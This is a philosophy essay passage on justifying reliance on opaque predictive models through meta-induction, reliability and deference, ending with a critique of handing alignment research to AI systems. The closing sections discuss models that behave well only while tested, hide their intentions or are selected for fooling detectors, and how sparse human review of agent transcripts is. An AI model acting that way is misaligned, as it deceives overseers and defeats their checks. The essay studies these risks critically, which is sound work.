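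The proof follows W, the sum of the K weights before she scales them to add up to 1. W starts at K, because each method begins with no losses and e⁰ is 1. It can never fall below the weight of the best method, whose total loss we can call L\*. If her own loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). This is because she can do badly only if the methods with most of the weight do badly, and those methods then lose weight. If L is now her own total loss after n rounds, it follows that

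e^(−ηL\*) ≤ K × e^(−ηL + nη²/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L\* ≤ (ln K)/η + nη/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K / n), where it equals √(n ln K / 2). Dividing by n gives the bound. The proof does not depend on the future resembling the past, or on any sequence of events being more probable than another.

The firm's ten systems show how this works in practice. One of them is right 98% of the time and the other nine 60% of the time. For 1,000 rounds η is about 0.136, and if the errors come at a steady rate, the weights shift like this:

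| Alloys loaded so far | Weight of the good system | Weight of the other nine together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 50 | 59% | 41% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% |
| 200 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

After 1,000 alloys, the good system has lost 20 points and the engineer about 37, which is within her maximum of 54 under the bound. She now defers to an opaque system because of its record alone, following a rule with a mathematical guarantee.

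Simpler rules have no such guarantee. If she weighted the systems by their success rates, the good one would never get more than about 15% of the weight, and she would lose about 0.34 per alloy indefinitely. Copying whichever system is ahead works well here but can fail badly when the lead keeps changing. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* gives a related example with two methods, one that always predicts 1 and one that always predicts 0. If the engineer can answer only "hold" or "crack", an unlucky sequence could make her wrong every time, although one of the two methods would be right at least half the time. She can avoid this by choosing her answer at random, with the weights as probabilities. The bound then applies to her expected number of errors, as long as her choice doesn't affect how the alloys behave.

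Meta-induction initially favours neither human concepts nor the machine's. A metallurgist in the pool of predictors would start with the same weight as each of the systems and would gain weight relative to them only where he predicted better. Schurz defends ordinary scientific induction against clairvoyance and guesswork on the basis of its better record, so anyone who accepts his defence has no ground for refusing an opaque method with an even better record.

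Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that for any two learning methods there are, loosely speaking, as many prior probability distributions that favour the first as favour the second. Three untested alloys, for example, can turn out in eight ways. If all eight are equally probable, any set of three predictions will get 1.5 right on average. Wolpert claims that Schurz's account favours a prior that suits induction, which Schurz (2023) denies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*. The proof above supports Schurz, since it doesn't use a prior over events. But if all outcomes were equally probable, the best of the ten systems would be right only slightly more than half the time, and the engineer would be guaranteed only to do not much worse than that.

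For this reason, Schurz separates following a method from believing what it predicts. If the best method is barely better than guessing, a rational person will still use it but suspend judgment about each prediction's truth. When people must act, he thinks they should adopt the probabilities that meta-induction recommends as their own degrees of belief. He also limits what they should believe. Someone can trust the planetary positions calculated from Newton's laws without believing in gravitational forces. Likewise, the engineer can trust the system's predictions without believing that Q is a real property of alloys.

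### What the bound leaves out

The comparison covers only the methods in the pool. If all ten systems were bad, she would do nearly as well as the least bad one. Adding methods raises the bound slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Over 1,000 rounds, going from ten methods to a million raises it only from 0.034 to 0.083.

In a follow-up paper, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019), Sterkenburg argues that Schurz needs a guarantee that still holds when people keep adding new methods. Schurz responds in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) by extending the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The formula suggests why there is such a limit. If the number of methods doubled every round, ln K would grow in proportion to n, and the last term would stay at about 0.59 however long she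 went on.

The weights also change only when somebody learns the outcome. If the firm never casts an alloy, or has to wait twenty years to see a part wear out, those predictions don't affect anyone's weight.

The most serious limitation for the engineer is that the bound applies to an average over many rounds. One more failure after 1,000 alloys adds less than 0.001 to her average loss, so the guarantee can hold even if failure on the next alloy is certain. She could instead start a new game for six-metal alloys, in which all ten systems have equal weight again. For a single round, the bound's last term is then √(2.303 / 2), or 1.07, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1.

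Keeping the old weights could be worse. Suppose the firm switches entirely to six-metal alloys after the first 1,000, that the good system now does no better than a coin toss, and that one of the other nine is right 98% of the time. The good system's lead of 380 points would shrink by an average of 0.48 points per alloy, so the two would not have equal weight until almost 800 more alloys had been tested. The bound would still be true throughout, because it compares total losses since the beginning.

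Schurz accepts a restriction of this kind, writing that a method's justification is relative to the prediction targets on which people have determined its record. His theorem doesn't settle whether six-metal alloys are the same target as four-metal ones, which is the generality problem again.

Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, identifies a problem that arises even without a change of target. For any method with a good record, there is another that has made all the same predictions so far but will make a different one in the next round. The two have the same losses and therefore the same weight. Suppose someone adds to the pool a system that copies the good system's predictions for alloys of up to four metals and reverses them for alloys of more than four. After 1,000 alloys, each system has almost half the weight. When the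 engineer asks about an alloy of six metals, one predicts 1 and the other 0, and her weighted average is 0.5.

Schurz has proposed keeping such methods out of the pool because they are more complex, meaning that the shortest program for them is longer. This would exclude the twin whatever Q is, because the twin is the original program with an extra instruction. Bakshi objects that preferring simple methods assumes something about what the world is like, which is the kind of inductive assumption meta-induction was supposed to do without. This objection seems right. Schurz's proposal also wouldn't help the engineer much, because she is worried that the system itself, rather than the twin, is wrong about large alloys, and a short program can be wrong about them too.

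### Justified for now

Sterkenburg thinks Schurz's argument arguably comes closer to justifying induction than any before it, but he makes two criticisms that also apply to opaque systems. The first is that one can favour a method without following it. A method with 30% of the weight is far ahead of seventy rivals with 1% each, but together they can still outvote it. A method needs a very large lead before the weighted average matches its predictions. Sterkenburg doubts that science as a whole has such a lead over its competitors, but the good alloy system clearly has one over the other nine. Henderson's *Crossing Levels* (2023) also questions the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction. According to Schurz's *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023), she objects to an approximation condition that she thinks this step requires, and he replies that a much weaker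 condition is enough.

Sterkenburg's second criticism is that the argument justifies following the leading method only for now. That method could start to fail tomorrow, and meta-induction would then favour another.

Schurz treats this as two objections. If "for now" means that new evidence could overturn the recommendation, he agrees and adds that the same is true of every scientific theory. He takes the objection more seriously if "for now" means that the recommendation covers only the next event. To answer it, he looks for cases where people can justify a belief about many future events at once.

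Schurz's condition is exchangeability. A probability forecast is exchangeable if it depends only on how often each outcome has occurred, and not on the order. Schurz proposes playing many prediction games with the same kind of event, changing the order and predicting further ahead. The events can be past ones, as long as nobody used them to design the methods. The pool of methods must include one that projects the observed frequency and others that always predict one particular outcome, so that a change in the frequency would show up. If the weighted forecast is still nearly exchangeable in all these games, he thinks people are justified in believing that a stable probability governs the events.

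He then applies the procedure to a method's successes, which would turn its record into an estimate of its reliability. Reliabilists need such an estimate, and this approach would be an advance on Van Cleve because a method can fail the test.

The assumption that order makes no difference fails for the alloy system as a whole. Suppose the firm had tested its alloys in order of the number of metals. Someone who projected the error rate of the first 1,900 would have expected one or two errors among the last 100, which had four metals, but there were 12. Someone who had started with the four-metal alloys would have expected 48 errors among the 400 with three metals, but there were 13. The engineer therefore has no single reliability figure to apply to six-metal alloys. Among the two-metal alloys alone, the order may well make no difference, and the estimate of 1% could still hold.

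Schurz allows that people sometimes go further than any such test. Biologists who say that all ravens are black usually mean for the foreseeable future, but chemists hold that salt will always dissolve in water, because they can explain why it does. This step is an inference to the best explanation, which some philosophers reject, and Schurz doesn't claim that meta-induction supports it. But it gives human concepts an advantage over Q that a longer record would not remove. A metallurgist who knows why hardness prevents a certain kind of failure can ask whether the same cause will operate with six metals. The engineer may suspect that some law explains Q's success, but she can't tell whether it holds for her alloy.

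## Extending trust step by step, and deciding how far to defer

The firm can still find out how far the system's accuracy extends by adding one metal at a time and load-testing some of the new alloys. Suppose it retrains the system on more three- and four-metal alloys, and fresh tests show that the new version is right about 98% of the time for alloys of two, three or four metals. The laboratory then picks 60 five-metal recipes at random, and the system gets all of them right. By the rule of three, its error rate for five-metal alloys is at most about 5%.

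This removes one of the engineer's worries, because a system that could only guess outside its training range would get 60 in a row right about once in a billion billion attempts. But a system that started guessing at six metals would pass this test as easily as one that stayed accurate, so the 60 results don't show whether this system is accurate at six.

The firm can study more steps of this kind with alloys it has already loaded. It could train one version on two-metal alloys alone and test it with three metals, then train another on alloys of two and three metals and test it with four. Suppose accuracy survives both of these steps as well as the step to five. If the engineer started with no opinion about how often a step succeeds, and she regards the steps as alike, then after k successes the chance that the next m steps will all succeed is

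(k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

After three successes, she can be 80% confident of the next step but only 29% confident of the next ten.

Loading 60 six-metal alloys would cost the same as loading 60 five-metal ones, and she would learn much more about her own alloy. Small steps are mainly useful when nobody can check the distant cases or when an error there would be too dangerous to risk.

### Signal, noise and artifacts

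A successful step gives the engineer more reason to rely on Q, but it doesn't show that Q is a real property of alloys. Buckner adds a third possibility, the artifact, to signal and noise. A signal exists in the world whether or not anyone measures it. Noise is a chance pattern in the training data that stops predicting anything once new data come in. An artifact comes from the way an instrument interacts with the world, as lens flare does. The bright spots in a photograph return whenever the sun shines into the same lens, so someone who knew nothing about lenses could use them to predict where the sun is, even though the spots aren't in the sky.

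Buckner also mentions the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves. The sum overshoots next to the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is but distorts the signal's height there, so it could help someone counting heartbeats and mislead someone measuring the heart's voltage.

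Buckner applies the distinction to the features that Ilyas and colleagues found in altered pictures that classifiers mislabel. A network trained only on such pictures, with labels that look wrong to people, still classified ordinary new pictures well, so the features were not noise. Buckner accepts this but warns that some of the features may be artifacts of the networks.

Fresh tests can expose noise, but an artifact keeps passing them as long as the instrument and the circumstances stay the same. If Q is an artifact of how the system processes recipes, it could predict strength for recipes with up to five metals and fail for recipes with six. A real property can also stop predicting strength, so knowing whether Q is an artifact wouldn't tell the engineer which predictions to believe. The distinction does show that she needs a theory of where Q comes from, which nobody has. Once people understand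 an artifact's source, they can work out when to use it. Weather forecasters, for example, measure how fast a storm is approaching with the same effect that makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes.

### Agreement and warnings

Researchers who can't check an instrument against the truth often compare it with instruments of other kinds. Sociologists call this triangulation, and Buckner recommends it for neural networks. If networks that differ in design all find the same feature, the feature is less likely to be an artifact of one design. But nobody knows which differences matter. Pictures altered to fool one network often fool others too, even into giving the same wrong label.

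Suppose three systems are each wrong about 10% of six-metal alloys, and they all make the same prediction about the engineer's alloy. If their errors are unrelated, a unanimous prediction is wrong only 0.14% of the time. If half of each system's errors come from a flaw that all three share, a unanimous prediction is wrong 5.8% of the time, about forty times as often. The engineer can't tell whether the systems share a flaw from how often they agree alone, because systems with the shared flaw would agree on about 86% of alloys, and so would three systems with unrelated errors that were each wrong only 5% of the time.

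The firm could also add a program that warns the engineer when a recipe is unlike the training data. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions such programs as one alternative to explaining a model. A warning would mean that the error rates from the firm's tests may not apply.

If 1% of recipes are unfamiliar, and the program flags 90% of these and 5% of the others, then a recipe without a flag is unfamiliar only about 0.1% of the time. However, the firm can measure that 90% only on the kinds of unfamiliar recipe it thinks to try. A program that looked for strange boards or illegal moves would have missed the rings that defeated KataGo. A flag also doesn't mean the prediction is wrong, because about 85% of the flagged recipes would be familiar, and the engineer would have no error rate for the rest.

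### What an explanation would add

Someone may work out what the system is doing, for instance that Q depends mostly on the ratio of nickel to chromium. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this still wouldn't justify a claim about what makes alloys strong. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Neither check compares how the model works with how the world works. Oh and Jin conclude that even perfect results on both checks wouldn't show that the two match, and they support this with three cases.

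In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks had partly learned to tell the sources apart, for example by using the markers that show which side of the image is left. At new hospitals, their performance fell by about half. The explanations of what the networks relied on were faithful, but they showed the use of a marker in the same way as the use of the lungs. People had to know something about X-rays to see that using the marker was a mistake.

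In Oh and Jin's second case, the misleading feature, which might be the way staff position patients, accompanies the disease in every hospital that anyone can test. More data would not distinguish a model that relies on posture from one that detects the disease, because both would make identical predictions about every patient. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but somebody has to arrange that on purpose, and they would need to already think of posture and disease as separate things.

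The third case is a model that gives the right answer for every possible input. Even then, another model could reach the same answers in a different way, just as one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up a table. So a faithful explanation of how a perfect model works would also describe the phenomenon only by luck.

The engineer need not worry about this last case. Oh and Jin accept that a reliable model can justify belief in its predictions, so if the system were right about every possible alloy, she could build the part. The second case matters more to her, because a six-metal alloy might be the first to separate two features that have always gone together. An explanation could help here by showing, for example, that Q depends partly on a trace element in one supplier's nickel. She could then ask the laboratory to cast the same alloys without it. Her suspicion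 of the trace element would come from metallurgy, as Oh and Jin say it must, but she would not have known which alloys to cast without the explanation.

### Right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses the same X-rays to argue for a stricter standard than reliability. In his view, even if the networks had proved reliable in practice while partly using the space above a patient's shoulders, a hospital still shouldn't trust them, because its staff couldn't know that a diagnosis was correct. He compares the staff to someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. High accuracy also doesn't show that a program can detect a disease. If 2% of patients have the disease, a program that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

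He therefore also asks for robustness, which he makes precise using the safety condition on knowledge. A belief is safe if it is also true in all the similar situations in which the person would hold it. Suppose a system mistakes SARS for Covid-19, and a hospital has many SARS patients. Even the system's correct diagnoses of Covid-19 are unsafe, because it could easily have given the same diagnosis to a patient with SARS.

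A system can meet the safety condition even if it uses irrelevant information. Imagine a system that has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and that also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if the result is above 0.5 and "0" otherwise. A faithful explanation would show that it uses y, and an inspector might well reject it for that. But the result is 0 when x is 0, and 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, so the system is always right. Safety also doesn't require a system to withstand every possible attack. People can know a zebra when they see one, although somebody could dress up a mule to fool them. In Vandenburgh's view, the possibility of such a trick undermines safety only if the trick is likely where the system is used.

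The engineer can run a version of this test without casting anything. She takes a recipe, changes something that metallurgists are sure makes no difference, and asks the system again. If the prediction flips, one of the two answers is wrong. If it doesn't, she has a little more reason to think the system uses the right features, at least for that change.

A reliabilist could reply that all this concerns knowledge, while the engineer wants a justified belief. Vandenburgh anticipates this reply and holds that people should believe and act only on what they know. His condition is also closer to reliabilism than he suggests. He thinks an error plausibly counts as a nearby possibility when its probability is above some threshold. The engineer would therefore again need a low error rate among similar cases and have to say which cases are similar. Vandenburgh adds the requirement to look at cases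 that haven't come up yet.

### A principle of deference

If the engineer decides to rely on the system, she still has to decide how much. Complete deference would mean adopting its probabilities as her own:

P(A | the system gives A a probability of x) = x

If the system gives a two-metal alloy a 97% chance of holding, she should be 97% confident too. The firm can test whether the system deserves this by checking whether about 97% of the alloys to which it gave that figure did hold. But a test of this kind covers only the kinds of alloy in it, so she should restrict the principle to a range R:

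P(A | the system gives A a probability of x, and the case is in R) = x

The principle gives her no figure outside R. Without this restriction, someone watching KataGo would have been over 99% confident that it would win games it was about to lose.

The principle also leaves open what she should do with her own reasons. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons for and against a claim. Jennifer Lackey rejects this and treats an expert as an adviser, whose opinion is further evidence to add to the rest. If E is the engineer's other evidence, Zagzebski's view amounts to

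P(A | the system gives A a probability of x, and E) = x

whereas on Lackey's view E can still raise or lower the figure.

Both were writing about people. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) points out that AI systems raise the same question, although they probably have no beliefs or intentions and so can't literally be authorities. He suggests reasoning about them as if they were human informants when the resemblance is close enough for the question being asked. It seems close enough here, because the answer depends on whether the system has already used the engineer's evidence.

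The best case for replacement is the engineer who overruled the system on 100 alloys because he disliked their looks, and whose success rate fell from 98% to 93%. The system already had the recipes, and his dislike added no information. Lackey's main objection to replacement is that someone who sets aside all her own reasons has no way to notice that an authority has gone badly wrong. This objection applies especially to the alloy system, because it receives only a recipe. An engineer who knows that the factory will cool the part too fast would be foolish to keep the system's figure. She does best to replace her own opinions about the recipe with the system's, as long as the alloy is in range, and to keep any evidence that the system never received.

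### When to act on a prediction

Suppose a six-metal part that holds earns the firm €1,000 and one that breaks costs it €9,000. If p is the chance that "hold" is right, the firm can expect to make

1,000p − 9,000(1 − p)

euros by building the part. This is positive only if p is above 90%. The engineer thinks that the system's 98% accuracy may carry over to six metals, and that otherwise it does no better than a coin toss. If she gives the first possibility a chance of 70%, then p is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 50%, or 83.6%.

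| Chance that the 98% carries over | Chance that "hold" is right | Expected result | Build the part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 83.6% | A loss of €640 | No |
| 83.3% | 90% | Zero | Either |
| 90% | 93.2% | A gain of €320 | Yes |

The record can't tell her how likely its accuracy is to carry over, but loading six-metal alloys can. Two correct predictions would raise her 70% to 90%, and she could then build the part. One wrong prediction would bring the 90% down to 26%, and the chance that "hold" is right down to 63%. (Her opinion moves this fast because she considers only two possibilities. If the system might also be right 85% of the time, two successes would tell her much less.)

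Whether the engineer follows Zagzebski or Lackey can also change her decision. Suppose she is 83.6% confident that the alloy will hold, and a metallurgist who judges 70% of such alloys correctly also expects it to hold. If she adds his opinion to the system's, as Lackey's view allows, and his errors are unrelated to the system's, her confidence rises to 92.2% and she should build. If the system's output replaces all her other reasons, as on Zagzebski's view, her confidence stays at 83.6% and she should not build.

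The original system was wrong about 12% of four-metal alloys. Even if she were certain that its accuracy would carry over, the probability that its prediction was right would be 88%, which is too low to justify building the part.

### Handing safety research to AI systems

Some researchers propose handing much of the work on AI safety to AI systems, mostly alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. AI systems already do some of this research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current models can take a description of an experiment and, with some supervision, write the code, run it and plot the results. Under these proposals, people would also rely on conclusions that they can't fully check.

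*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, calls this a deference argument. A developer would argue that a system is safe because credible AI advisors judge it to be. The advisors would have to be at least as competent and well informed as the people they advise, and give their best judgment whenever they could.

Clymer (2025), in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, turns these into two conditions, capability and trust. The evidence for capability would come mostly from a track record. Researchers would use the AI agents for months and compare them with human staff. Because a new system has no long record, developers could also leave all safety research from a certain year out of its training data and see whether the system rediscovers the results. This would be a good independent check if none of that research leaked into the training data. But it covers only results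 that people could recognize as correct, and the agents are supposed to go beyond those.

Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish, since a system might behave well only while people are testing it. He argues that if developers can rule this out, and the new work is similar to what they have tested, then good behaviour will probably carry over. However, a system can fail on new kinds of case without deceiving anyone, as KataGo and the AI weather models did. So the argument depends heavily on how similar the new work is to the tested work.

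Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied by asking how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones can be justified in trusting an AI system to give them good ones. Training rewards whatever convinces the judges, including bad arguments they mistake for good ones. Clymer answered with a chain of small steps. Developers would build a system that faithfully simulates a top researcher working for three months, that system would build one that simulates six months of work, and so on. After twelve doublings, a system would simulate about a thousand years of work.

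If each step has a 95% chance of preserving the system's trustworthiness, all twelve will do so only 54% of the time. A 90% chance overall would require about 99.1% at each step. Clymer objects that errors need not build up, because each system can look for faults in the next and repair them, though he admits he doesn't know whether they would succeed. Repairs would improve the chance at each step, but the chances would still have to be multiplied together. Also, the firm would load new alloys at every step, whereas in Clymer's chain the earlier systems examine the later ones, so a flaw they all share could survive every examination.

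Clymer later explained that the chain was only an illustration. He expects developers to train AI systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Another reader pointed out that developers would then have to hope that success on these tasks carries over to questions nobody can check. A record on checkable tasks can't support that hope by itself, for the same reason that the engineer's record couldn't settle the question about six metals.

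Clymer asks only whether handing over the work is safer than keeping people in charge. That standard is reasonable if somebody has to do the work now, because a system that is right 83.6% of the time is better than a committee that is right 70% of the time. But the engineer can also decide not to build the part, and this comparison leaves that option out.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, relies on the track record more narrowly. He distinguishes judging a system's outputs from judging the process that produces them, and he is more hopeful about experimental research than about conceptual research, because experiments are easier to check. He would use AI systems for experiments first, including experiments on how to oversee conceptual work. A good record in experiments would then support trust in conceptual work only indirectly, through oversight methods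 that people had tested. This seems a better use of a record than projecting it from one kind of research to the other. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy worries that AI systems might get good at making AI more powerful before anyone can tell whether they are good at making it safe. People can measure progress in AI capabilities by things like revenue, but for alignment they have only their own judgment, which may be faulty.

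The most detailed case against relying on such research comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents' safety assessments could be badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Many of the tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgment about them is systematically flawed. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

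Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine the evidence. Suppose ten experiments each give a result that is twice as likely if a new model is safe as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, someone who treats the results as independent will be 99.9% confident that the model is safe. But if all ten depend on one doubtful assumption and together are worth no more than a single experiment, she should be only 67% confident. This overconfidence can occur even if all ten results are correct. AI agents make it more likely because they may share the same training and even the same weights.

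In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. In the engineer's terms, the harm from an error is far more than nine times the gain. If it were 999 times the gain, she should act only if she is more than 99.9% confident, and an accuracy of 98% would not be enough even if she were certain that it carried over.

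### Findings that should end deference

A wrong prediction about a new kind of case can be enough to stop the engineer, as the drop from 90% to 26% showed. For safety research, some findings should have the same effect even if nobody has caught an error, because they make the record worthless.

Sometimes a test can't tell good systems from bad ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a misaligned model is as likely to pass as an aligned one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand passes provide no evidence of alignment. This doesn't show that the models in use are misaligned, but developers should stop relying on those passes.

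Signs that a system is hiding its intentions are more serious. Developers could train the system until the sign disappears, but one of Clymer's readers warned that this would probably just make it better at hiding. Another suggested keeping some detection methods out of training and using them only to decide which newly trained models to keep, much as the firm tests its system on alloys it hasn't trained on. A third replied that repeated selection could still favour models that fool the detector, only more slowly. Whatever the developers do next, they can't rely on the system's old record, because its successes may have been part of the concealment.

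Developers should also stop if their reviewers can't find errors that the developers have planted in the AI systems' research. If the reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors and also find nine real ones, there were probably about ten real ones, so about one is still missing. If they catch only four of the 20 and find nine real ones, there were probably about 45. Even a good result may be too optimistic, because people would plant the kinds of error that people make, and reviewers may be worse at catching the kinds that AI systems make.

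All of this depends on people checking the AI's work. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's reports that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. Even if those 50 were a random sample of all transcripts and people found nothing wrong for a year, the rule of three would only bound the share of harmful transcripts at about 0.12%. At 50 million transcripts a week, that allows for nearly 58,000 harmful ones a week. Because the 50 actually come from the flagged transcripts, reading them is a sensible way to find behaviour that the monitors can detect, but it provides no estimate of what they miss. To estimate that, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors did not flag.
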